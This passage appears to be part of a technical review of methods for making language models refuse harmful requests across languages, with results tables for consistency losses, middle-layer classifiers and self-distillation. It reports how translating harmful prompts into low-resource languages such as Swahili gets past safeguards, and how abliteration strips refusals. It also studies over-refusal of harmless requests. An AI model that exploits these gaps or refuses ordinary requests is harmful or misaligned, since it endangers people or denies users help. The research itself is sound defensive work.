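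MLC worked about equally well in smaller Qwen models, as these safety rates on the main test show.

| Qwen-2.5 size | Average: before | Average: DPO | Average: DPO+MLC | Swahili: before | Swahili: DPO | Swahili: DPO+MLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 50.2 | 66.5 | 94.1 | 17.2 | 40.6 | 91.7 |
| 3B | 53.7 | 63.7 | 92.5 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 85.6 |
| 7B | 59.6 | 66.4 | 95.9 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 |

English-only DPO helped Swahili less as the models got larger. Bu and colleagues suggest that small models have to use more of the same internal components across languages, while larger ones have enough capacity to develop separate components for each. Krasnodębska and colleagues found a similar pattern, with English-only DPO leaving their 70B model less safe on average than their 8B one. If this pattern holds for larger models, they will need an explicit term such as MLC more than small ones do.

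MLC also improved multilingual safety when added to SFT, SimPO and ORPO. The gains were larger with DPO and SimPO than with SFT and ORPO, which makes sense because the consistency term can only spread to other languages what the model learned from its English training.

The method also needs relatively little training text. English-only DPO used about 0.59 million training tokens, MLC raised this to 1.8 million, and MPO needed about 15 million. Prompts are much shorter than answers, so translating only the prompts avoids having to translate most of the text.

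### The cost in general ability

Bu and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English, and MMMLU-lite, a version in 14 other languages. English scores barely changed. On MMMLU-lite, Qwen's score fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. MMMLU-lite has almost 20,000 questions, so neither change is likely to be due to chance. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Gemma being the stronger multilingual model, but two models are too few to be sure.

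The next table shows how Qwen's results changed with the design of the loss and the quality of the translated prompts.

| Version | Safety rate (%) | PAG | MMMLU-lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.6 | 0.504 | 55.2 |
| DPO | 66.4 | 0.544 | 54.6 |
| DPO+MLC | 95.9 | 0.970 | 52.7 |
| Without the projection | 98.1 | 0.973 | 47.4 |
| Autoencoder instead of projection | 83.2 | 0.857 | 47.4 |
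| Pairwise cosine loss | 98.1 | 0.971 | 45.9 |
| Prompts translated by NLLB, a weaker system | 96.8 | 0.973 | 47.8 |
| 30% of translated prompts corrupted | 96.6 | 0.961 | 45.8 |

The projection loosens the constraint, because the hidden states only have to agree in the features that $W$ picks out. In principle, training could satisfy the loss by changing only $W$ and $b$, not the model. The version without a projection was even safer, which rules this out as the main explanation, but it did much more damage to general ability, as did the cosine loss.

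Translation quality had almost no effect on safety. The team corrupted the prompts by cutting sentences short or inserting random characters and unrelated text. They conclude that safety is a high-level property of a request that survives moderate noise. But the result could also mean that the model had simply learned to refuse most things in Swahili, in which case it wouldn't matter much whether the prompts were faithful translations.

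The strength of the consistency term, $\lambda$, also matters. Safety peaked at about 0.8, but at 0.2 to 0.4, Qwen's MMMLU-lite score was higher than before training. A developer could therefore avoid losing general knowledge by accepting somewhat less safety.

Multiple-choice exams don't measure another drawback. In their case studies, Bu and colleagues note that the model often answers in English when the prompt is in a low-resource language, though they don't give a rate. This probably happens because the method uses the final layer, whose hidden state at the last prompt token determines the probabilities of the answer's first token. If that state is nearly the same for the Swahili prompt as for the English one, the model will tend to begin both answers with the same word, usually an English one.

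### The choice of layer

The team repeated the Qwen experiment with the consistency term at different depths. Safety and pairwise agreement rose as the layer got deeper, levelling off near the final layers. MMMLU-lite scores improved when the term acted on middle-to-late layers and dropped when it acted on the final one. English knowledge stayed the same at every depth. Applying the term to a middle layer therefore gives somewhat less safety but better general ability in other languages.

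The likely reason is the difference between middle and final layers that Tran and colleagues relied on in LaCoMSA. Forcing agreement in the last layers interferes with writing in a particular language, but if agreement is forced only in the middle layers, later layers can still process the languages differently, including in determining whether the model refuses.

A developer could also train for agreement between answers instead of between hidden states. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*. Their method, direct consistency optimisation, penalises differences between the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers and those that result from a round trip through another language. It also keeps the model close to a frozen reference copy. The method made several models more consistent across 26 languages. Like MLC's extra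 term, the penalty encourages agreement whether or not the answers are safe.

### Whether languages share a direction for harm

MLC is most promising if models already represent harmfulness similarly across languages, so that training only has to strengthen that similarity. The evidence is mixed. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, which covers 14 languages, found that the internal direction that controls refusal in English carries over surprisingly well to the others.

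Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, got a very different result in four African languages. They calculated each model's refusal direction as in abliteration, from the average difference between harmful and safe prompts, once in English ($d^{a}$) and once in each target language ($d^{t}$). They then measured how much of the English direction each target language retained:

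$$\text{retained} = \frac{d^{a} \cdot d^{t}}{d^{a} \cdot d^{a}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means that going from a safe prompt to a harmful one moves the hidden state as far along the English direction as it does in English. 0% means no movement along that direction, and a negative value means movement in the opposite direction. The table gives the percentages at layer 16 for direct translations of English prompts that native speakers corrected.

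| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

With one exception, the English signal almost disappears, which would explain why English-only DPO did so little for Qwen in Swahili. It also makes MLC's results more impressive, because the method must have built a connection that barely existed, unless the model learned to refuse Swahili prompts whether or not they were harmful.

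A model with a low figure for a language may still be able to recognise harm in it. Oppong and colleagues looked at a single direction in each model, and the information could lie along other directions in the hidden states. They also did not test the models' answers.

### A classifier in the middle layers

A second method makes direct use of such information. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, look for the layer in which prompts group most clearly by meaning instead of by language. They give a set of translated prompts two silhouette scores, which measure how tightly items cluster within their groups. One score, $S_{\text{meaning}}$, groups each prompt with its translations, and the other, $S_{\text{language}}$, groups all the prompts in the same language. The chosen layer is

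$$l^* = \arg\max_l \big[S_{\text{meaning}}(l) - S_{\text{language}}(l)\big]$$

In the seven models they examined, this layer lies between 44% and 68% of the way through the network. For Llama 3.1 8B it is layer 14 of 32.

The team then freezes the model and trains a small classifier on this layer to label prompts as harmful or benign. Finally, they train the model with a loss like KTO to write its answers using the classifier's output as an extra input. LASA therefore teaches the distinction between harmful and benign prompts, which MLC's consistency term leaves out. It also needs no data in the target language, because training covers only English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows the ASR in Swahili, in per cent.

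| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: MultiJail | Llama 3.1 8B: HarmBench | Qwen-2.5-7B: MultiJail | Qwen-2.5-7B: HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 58 | 56 | 86 |
| DPO | 19 | 29 | 47 | 70 |
| MPO | 28 | 31 | 46 | 72 |
| ORPO | 28 | 23 | 45 | 56 |
| LASA | 8 | 16 | 13 | 25 |

LASA's success with Qwen suggests that the model has a usable representation of harm in Swahili. Oppong and colleagues found a retained signal of about −1% in Swahili, but their measure uses only one direction, while a small classifier can combine many features of a hidden state. A quarter of the Swahili HarmBench prompts still succeeded, so the transfer is far from complete.

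LASA and MLC work best at different layers. LASA did worst near the start and end of the network. With the classifier on the final layer of Llama, the average ASR was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% in the middle and 4.4% for ordinary KTO. MLC was safest with the final layer. This is probably because LASA's classifier reads a frozen layer, so it needs one where the representations already agree across languages, whereas MLC changes the layers to make the representations agree.

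LASA also depends on how well the model understands the language. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier's accuracy on Swahili prompts rose with the model's score on a Swahili knowledge exam, quickly at first, then more slowly. LASA showed a similar limit on prompts written partly in emoji. It cut the ASR from 29% to 3% when the emoji closely matched the words they replaced. It was less effective when the meaning took several steps to work out, because its classifier sits halfway through the network and can't use a meaning the model hasn't yet worked out. The ASR was then 11%, compared with 4% for ORPO.

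## Self-distillation from the strongest language

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are copies of the same model with different prompts. For multilingual safety, the teacher's prompt includes the English version of a request, while the student's contains only the Swahili version. If the model refuses the request in English, that refusal can guide the student, so no person or stronger model has to write one.

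### Training on translated answers

An early form of this idea is SDRRL (self-distillation from resource-rich languages), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models through Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages*. Its aim was general ability rather than safety. It builds training data as follows:

1. The model answers a set of English questions. The data set mixes these answers with existing reference answers in roughly equal numbers.
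2. A translation system translates the questions and answers into the target language, and an automatic quality check removes the worst translations.
3. The questions and answers appear in all four combinations of the two languages, such as a Korean question with an English answer.
4. A bilingual dictionary replaces about 15% of the words it covers in each question with their translations.

The researchers also add two sets of exercises, on translation and on completing sentences, based on a small collection of existing translations. The loss is ordinary SFT, averaged separately over each of the six resulting sets $D_d$:

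$$L_{\text{SDRRL}}(\theta) = -\sum_{d} \frac{1}{|D_d|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_d} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

On a reading test in 14 target languages, Llama 2 7B averaged 50.6% with SDRRL and 48.3% with SFT on translated reference answers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the model's own answers from SDRRL, the score fell to 48.6%, so those answers account for most of the gain.

For safety training, SDRRL still has the weakness of any method that trains on translated refusals.

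### A teacher that reads the English prompt

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* introduces multilingual self-distillation (MSD), which uses only parallel prompts and needs no ready-made answers in any language. For example, when the student receives a harmful request in Swahili, the teacher receives the same request, its English version, and an instruction to analyse the English version for safety problems, refuse politely if it is unsafe, answer helpfully if it is safe, and reply in the language of the original request.

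The loss compares the two models' probabilities for each token of an answer $y$:

$$L_{\text{MSD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_S^{k}\,\big\|\,p_T^{k}\big)\right]$$

$$p_S^{k} = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x^{t}, y_{<k}), \qquad p_T^{k} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x^{t}, x^{a}, c, y_{<k})$$

Here $x^t$ is the prompt in the target language, $x^a$ is its English version and $c$ is the instruction. $p_S^k$ and $p_T^k$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for every possible $k$-th token, given the same first $k-1$ tokens. Training changes only the student. Compared with the general formula from the first section, this objective has no ordinary losses, and the next-token probabilities are what must agree.

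MSD gives a richer training signal than SFT. SFT uses only the token that came next in one particular answer, while MSD uses the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

### Reverse KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. MSD uses the version known as reverse KL:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_{v} p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

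The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. Each term is multiplied by the student's probability, so the divergence is large when the student often generates tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. Forward KL swaps the two models and is large when the student assigns very low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher.

This invented example shows why the choice matters for refusals. The teacher is almost certain to refuse but could begin its refusal in two ways. The table treats each Swahili word as one token.

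| First token | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Samahani* ("sorry") | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| *Siwezi* ("I can't") | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| *Hatua* ("step"), which starts a harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Reverse KL from teacher | – | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Forward KL from teacher | – | 1.57 | 0.31 |

Student A almost always refuses, nearly always with the same word. Student B starts a harmful answer 30% of the time. A is closer to the teacher under reverse KL, but B is much closer under forward KL because it uses both of the teacher's refusal words.

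Reverse KL also did modestly better in the experiments. The attack success rate on MultiJail was 10.0% for Qwen-3-8B and 2.0% for Llama 3 8B with reverse KL, compared with 12.8% and 2.7% with forward KL.

### Who writes the answer

The loss compares the student and the teacher on an answer $y$. The student generates $y$ in the on-policy version of MSD, and the teacher generates it in the off-policy version.

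Early in training, the student often gives harmful answers to Swahili prompts. On-policy training uses these answers, so it covers points where a harmful answer has begun but the teacher's probabilities may still favour switching to a refusal. Off-policy training uses text that consists mostly of refusals, so the student gets little practice at recovering from a harmful start.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, used the on-policy approach to teach mathematics in 17 African languages. The teacher's prompt included the English problem and its solution. The share of problems that the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved in at least one of 12 attempts rose from 9.1% to 15.5%. With GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, it reached only 9.2%. Liu and colleagues explain that a model learns little from a reward for correct answers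 if it hardly ever answers correctly, whereas self-distillation provides a signal at every token. Reinforcement learning would have the same problem with a model that hardly ever refuses in Swahili.

However, a teacher that continues the student's text can pick up the student's mistakes. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2026) call this "teacher drift" in *Knowing When to Teach*. In one Korean example, the student kept writing that a dodecagon has ten sides. The teacher predicted the correct number at the first two mentions but repeated the error at a later one, even though its prompt contained the solution. Drift tended to begin earlier in low-resource languages.

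As a remedy, Cho and colleagues cut each answer at the point where the teacher starts to assign the student's text about the same probability as the student does. They train on the part before the cut only if the teacher can still reach the correct solution from there. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on hard problems in ten languages to 25.1%, compared with 22.5% for the best earlier method.

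In safety training, drift would mean that the teacher continues instructions for a weapon because the student has already written half of them. MSD has no check for this. One could be added that keeps the student's partial answer only if the teacher still refuses when continuing from it.

### Token weights

A refusal usually depends on a few words, and the rest is politeness or explanation. MSD therefore multiplies each token's KL divergence by a weight. The weight is the product of the teacher's certainty and the student's disagreement:

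$$w_k = \left(1 - \frac{H_k}{\log K}\right)\Big(1 - p_S^{k}(y_k^{*})\Big)$$

$H_k$ is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities for its $K$ most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, so the first factor is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all $K$ are equally likely. The second factor is close to 1 if the student gives the teacher's most likely token, $y_k^*$, a very low probability.

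The weights are then rescaled so that they average 1 over the answer:

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{|y|\, w_k}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here is the calculation for an invented answer of two tokens.

| Token | Teacher's certainty | Student's disagreement | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word of the refusal | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.92 |
| Connecting word | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.75, so the first weight is $2 \times 0.72 / 0.75 = 1.92$. The same difference in probabilities now counts 24 times as much at the first token as at the second.

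Real weights are much less extreme. The MSD team had GPT-4o mark which parts of the student's answers to 1,000 training questions mattered for safety. Before rescaling, tokens in those parts had an average weight of 0.19 in Qwen-3-8B, compared with 0.11 for other tokens. The figures for Llama 3 8B were 0.18 and 0.12.

The student can also differ from the teacher in wording. In the earlier example with *Samahani* and *Siwezi*, a student that gave *Siwezi* a probability of 0.98 would refuse as reliably as student A. But the teacher's most probable word is *Samahani*, so the second factor would be at least 0.98 for this student and only 0.02 for student A.

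Token weights average 1 within every answer, so they can't give Swahili answers a larger share of the total weight than Italian ones. That share depends on how many prompts each language has, and the MSD data has the same number in each. Cho and colleagues control the share directly by averaging first within each language and then across languages, which their method needs because its checks may discard far more answers in some languages than in others. A developer could combine token weights with language weights.

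### Results in ten languages

The MSD team trained four models on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail, which covers six more languages. GPT-4o judged the answers, and invalid answers counted as failures. The table shows the ASR of Llama 3 8B, in per cent.

| Language | In training | Before | Off-policy MSD | On-policy MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
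| Chinese | Yes | 10.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Italian | No | 22.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Vietnamese | No | 13.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Korean | No | 17.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Thai | No | 10.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Swahili | No | 69.5 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Javanese | No | 39.4 | 11.1 | 5.1 |
| Average | – | 21.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The drop in Swahili is striking because the training data contained no Swahili. This is a harder test of transfer than the MLC experiment, where the models were already fairly safe in the unseen languages.

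The next table gives average ASRs on MultiJail for all four models, including the effect of the token weights. The "teacher" column gives the untrained model's ASR when its prompt includes the English version and the instruction.

| Model | Before | Teacher | Off-policy, equal weights | Off-policy, token weights | On-policy, equal weights | On-policy, token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
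| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.3 | 5.8 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.7 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from self-distillation. Adding token weights lowered the attack success rate by a further 0.4 to 2.9 points in every case. Two existing weighting schemes did slightly worse than these weights on Qwen-3-8B, with rates of 10.9% and 12.2%, and the second was also worse than equal weights.

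On-policy training was clearly better for two models and about as good for the other two, so teacher drift can't have done much harm overall. Qwen-3-8B improved least, mainly because it still gave invalid answers to most Swahili prompts.

The teacher column also shows how much a prompt can do without training. A developer could translate each user's request into English and add the instruction. Self-distillation builds the effect of that prompt into the model, so requests need translating only during training. After training, Llama 3 had a lower ASR than its teacher. It must therefore have learned something more general than the teacher's answers to particular prompts. This could be a better grasp of harmful requests or just a stronger tendency to refuse.

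MSD is slower than DPO and SFT because it generates answers during training. One pass over the data with Llama 3 on a single GPU took 2.1 hours for MSD, 1.35 for DPO and 1.05 for SFT. But when each method had 30 minutes of training, MSD reached an ASR of 2.7%, while the other two were above 11%.

### What the teacher needs to see

Earlier forms of on-policy self-distillation put the correct answer in the teacher's prompt, which for safety would be a ready-made refusal. The MSD paper compares this prompt with its own and with each half of its own. ASR is again the MultiJail average, and knowledge is the score on MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages. All figures are percentages.

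| Added to the teacher's prompt | Llama 3: ASR | Llama 3: knowledge | Qwen-3: ASR | Qwen-3: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.2 | 48.2 | 21.7 | 64.7 |
| Ready-made refusal | 11.6 | 18.6 | 11.7 | 66.7 |
| English version only | 7.0 | 30.3 | 15.6 | 66.2 |
| Instruction only | 8.0 | 34.6 | 11.6 | 67.2 |
| English version and instruction | 2.0 | 48.2 | 10.0 | 66.8 |

When the teacher's prompt included a ready-made refusal, Llama 3's knowledge score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The paper suggests that this setup leads the student to learn a shortcut instead of how to judge safety.

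That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the other rows. Llama 3 also lost a great deal of knowledge when the teacher had only the English version or only the instruction, although neither contains a refusal to copy. Qwen-3 lost nothing in any of the runs. Llama 3 seems fragile under this kind of training, and the experiment doesn't show why the full prompt avoids the damage.

The table also suggests that English may contribute little to Qwen-3's improvement. The instruction alone reduced its ASR to 11.6%, and adding the English version reduced it only slightly further, to 10.0%. The English version made a much bigger difference for Llama 3.

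### The choice of anchor and the frozen teacher

The team also trained Qwen-3-8B with Chinese as the anchor, giving the teacher the Chinese version of each prompt and a Chinese instruction. This worked nearly as well as using English. The ASR was 11.8% with on-policy training, compared with 10.0% for English, and 10.7% with off-policy training, compared with 9.9%.

Before training, Qwen-3's ASR was 6.3% in Chinese and 13.7% in English, but Chinese was a slightly worse anchor than English. With MPO and Qwen2.5, the safer language was the better anchor. For self-distillation, the model's safety with the full teacher prompt is more relevant, and a developer can measure it for each candidate language before training.

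Other work on self-distillation recommends updating the teacher as the student improves. After each step, a small share $\alpha$ of the student's parameters flows into the teacher's:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T + \alpha\,\theta_S$$

After 100 steps, the original parameters make up 37% of the teacher with $\alpha = 0.01$, but less than 1% with $\alpha = 0.05$. The table shows the results, in per cent, for on-policy training of Qwen-3-8B. The second test uses 500 translated prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

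| $\alpha$ | MultiJail ASR | PKU-SafeRLHF ASR | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 10.0 | 7.6 | 66.8 |
| 0.01 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 0.02 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 64.6 |
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 58.5 |

Slow teacher updates had mixed effects on safety and slightly reduced knowledge. With the fastest updates, the model failed more often on MultiJail than before training (21.7%), probably because the student's errors entered the teacher and then came back as training targets. MPO had a similar problem when the English reward gap was not held fixed.

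### When the teacher is unsafe or the prompt mistranslated

Like MPO, MSD can transfer only the safety that the model already has in the anchor language. It is therefore poorly suited to models with no earlier safety training. It is also poorly suited to models that can't reliably follow the teacher's instruction.

The method also depends on accurately translated prompts. As with preference pairs, if a harmful English prompt loses its harmful meaning in Swahili, the student learns to refuse a harmless question, because the teacher responds to the English version. If a harmless English prompt becomes harmful in Swahili, the student may learn to comply with a harmful request.

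The experiments did not test this. XSafety's translations went through two rounds of professional proofreading, and over 99% of a random sample passed inspection. Few low-resource languages have prompts of that quality. The MLC team corrupted some of their prompts and found little effect on safety, but their method takes its refusals from English training data, not from a teacher given both versions.

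### Copying refusals from another model

If a model's own English behaviour isn't safe enough, a developer could use a stronger model as the teacher. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They used SFT to train three smaller models on o1-mini's answers to the XSafety prompts. They couldn't use a loss like MSD's because OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-mini's token probabilities.

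The table gives the average ASR on MultiJail, in per cent. Invalid answers don't count as failures here, so the figures are lower than in the MSD experiments. On this measure, o1-mini itself had an ASR of 3.1%.

| Model | Before | All o1-mini answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on a safer model's answers made Gemma much less safe, raising its attack success rate by 16.6 points. Repeated runs gave similar results for Gemma and confirmed a smaller rise for Qwen3. Llama's change was not statistically significant.

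Zhang and colleagues blame part of the damage on "boundary" answers, which are harmless but discuss sensitive matters at length. Examples include answers about controversial history and careful replies to unsafe role-play. An AI judge classified about a third of o1-mini's answers as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen3 safer than before, but Gemma was still less safe than before.

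The filter probably helped, but it also removed over 40% of the training data, so some of the improvement may come from less training, especially for Gemma, which training harmed most. Filtering did not protect mathematical ability. Llama's score on a set of school problems was 70.4% before training, 62.6% after training on all the answers and 61.5% after training on the simple refusals.

Training on another model's answers doesn't always make a student less safe. In the MSD experiments, SFT on safe answers from GPT-4o cut Llama 3's ASR from 21.2% to 8.5%. GPT-4o was prompted to refuse unsafe requests, whereas o1-mini had no such instruction. But the same training cut Llama 3's knowledge score to 17.7%, about as low as when the self-distillation teacher had a ready-made refusal in its prompt.

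## Refusals of harmless requests and other costs

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Many of the experiments described so far used only harmful prompts for training and measured safety by that rate, so some of the gains may come from models that refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe help on only 0.4% of the translated HarmBench prompts, but Neuwinger and colleagues found that it also refused 32% of harmless prompts worded almost the same as the harmful ones.

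### Why refusals spread

A simplified model of refusal shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability $\sigma(b + wh)$, where $h$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The number $b$ is the model's general tendency to refuse in a given language, and $w$ is the extra push that harmfulness adds. If the training data contains only harmful prompts, the loss is $-\log \sigma(b+w)$, and

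$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -(1 - p_{\text{harmful}})$$

where $p_{\text{harmful}}$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Training therefore raises $b$ and $w$ by equal amounts. Raising $w$ makes the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but raising $b$ makes it refuse more of both.

In this invented example, training continues until the model refuses 95% of harmful requests in each language.

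| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ and $w$ before training | −4 and 5 | −4 and 2 |
| Harmful requests refused before (%) | 73 | 12 |
| Harmless requests refused before (%) | 2 | 2 |
| $b$ and $w$ after training | −3.0 and 6.0 | −1.5 and 4.5 |
| Harmful requests refused after (%) | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests refused after (%) | 5 | 18 |

The language that was furthest behind ends up with the most needless refusals, and a test in English would miss most of the damage.

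Real models have billions of parameters and may learn the distinction better than this. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) counted refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately in each language. Models often answered harmful prompts in lower-resource languages, even though their activations still distinguished these prompts from harmless ones. The signal was weaker than in high-resource languages, much like a small $w$. Training could therefore strengthen this signal, but a loss that rewards only refusals doesn't require it to.

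### The safety cost in released models

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how safety training affects the answers to harmless requests. They compared four released models with abliterated copies, whose refusals other developers had removed. GPT-5-mini read both answers to each prompt and judged which was more helpful. The safety cost in language $L$ is the rate at which it preferred the unaligned copy, and the marginal cost is the difference from English:

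$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L), \qquad \text{MSC}_L = \text{Cost}_L - \text{Cost}_{\text{English}}$$

The prompts came from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which collect harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process. Yoon and colleagues chose these benchmarks because ordinary tasks rarely trigger a refusal. For the same reason, an exam such as Global MMLU, which Krasnodębska and colleagues used to look for side effects, can't show whether a model refuses too much.

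The table gives the cost in English as a percentage and the additional cost in other languages in percentage points. Each figure is an average over the three test sets, with 100 prompts from each.

| Language | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (cost) | 17.5 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | +16.1 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +20.1 | +11.6 | +1.8 | −10.4 |
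| Arabic | +19.3 | +12.9 | +4.6 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +20.1 | +12.2 | +3.8 | −13.6 |
| Thai | +21.1 | +12.5 | −1.2 | −12.4 |
| Average marginal cost | +19.3 | +10.9 | +0.6 | −10.3 |

Non-English users bear a higher cost than English users with Gemma and Qwen2.5, but there is almost no difference on average with Llama, and English users bear the higher cost with Qwen3. The paper's abstract, however, says that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost.

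The break-even point for this cost is 50%. Gemma's cost in Korean is about 38%, so the judge still preferred the aligned model more often than the abliterated copy. One likely reason is that abliteration itself does some damage. Gemma's average score on a set of ordinary multilingual tasks fell from 66.0 to 62.2 after abliteration. The marginal cost is more informative if abliteration does similar damage in every language.

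Yoon and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison on ordinary requests. The average marginal cost fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and −0.1 for Qwen2.5, so about two thirds of Gemma's gap and all of Qwen2.5's seem specific to prompts that look dangerous. Comparing only answers of similar length reduced the original gaps to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. The judge agreed reasonably well with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese.

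Refusals explain much of the cost on OR-Bench-Hard, where Gemma refused 22% of the prompts in English and 53% in Vietnamese. They explain less on the easier sets. On XSTest, Gemma refused slightly fewer prompts in Korean (11%) than in English (15%), but its cost was much higher in Korean (38.2% against 21.0%). When both models answered, the judge usually preferred the answer with more usable detail or broader coverage, a difference that refusal counts don't measure.

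The paper's figures also show both weaker protection and higher cost in nine of the 20 combinations of model and language, although the paper says that most non-English languages face this "double penalty". The differences in protection are often tiny, at most about two percentage points for Gemma.

In a smaller experiment without abliteration, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also got another 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English but averaged 41.6% in four other languages, so helpfulness suffered most in the language of the safety data. If this holds more widely, safety training in more languages could extend the loss of helpfulness to those languages along with the protection.

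### Harmless twin prompts

MSafeTemp's templates offer a way to limit refusals of harmless requests. A template such as "How do I make [substance] at home?" is harmful if the slot contains an explosive and harmless if it contains soap. The two requests share a language and nearly all their wording, so a model can't handle both correctly by refusing everything in Swahili or everything that begins "How do I make".

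In the simplified model, training on an equal number of harmless twins adds $-\log(1-\sigma(b))$ to the loss. The derivative for the general tendency to refuse becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p_{\text{harmless}} - (1 - p_{\text{harmful}})$$

where $p_{\text{harmless}}$ is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Training now stops raising $b$ once the model refuses harmless requests as often as it fails to refuse harmful ones. After that, it can reduce both errors only by raising $w$.

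Good twins are hard to write, and an AI judge rejected almost half of the candidates for the training set. It sorted the rest into "direct" requests, which are safe to answer in full, and "bounded" ones, where a useful answer should leave out some dangerous detail. Neuwinger and colleagues trained on both but measured over-refusal only on the direct requests, because refusing a bounded one isn't clearly wrong.

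### Training on refusals and helpful answers

The team first used SFT on a mixture of refusals (about 10% of the training weight), answers to harmless requests (16%) and general instruction data (the remainder). The safety data covered 44 languages. They then sampled several answers from each fine-tuned model and built DPO pairs from them, preferring refusals to unsafe answers on harmful prompts and helpful answers to refusals on harmless ones. If a model hadn't refused a harmless prompt by itself, they instructed it to refuse so that they had a refusal for the pair.

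Of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus-8B, 91% favoured helping. The fine-tuned model rarely gave unsafe answers, so most harmful prompts produced no pair. The loss also included an SFT term:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\, L_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

As in CRPO, this term helps to keep the better answer likely. Because most better answers here are helpful replies, it also protects helpfulness.

The table shows results, in per cent, for four released chat models. ASR and over-refusal are averages over the 60 languages of the HarmBench version of MSafeTemp. "Separation" is 100 minus both error rates. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems in English.

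| Model and stage | ASR | Over-refusal | Separation | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 21.5 | 2.7 | 75.8 | 83.0 |
| After SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 67.3 | 75.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 15.9 | 4.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| After SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 84.2 | 67.9 |
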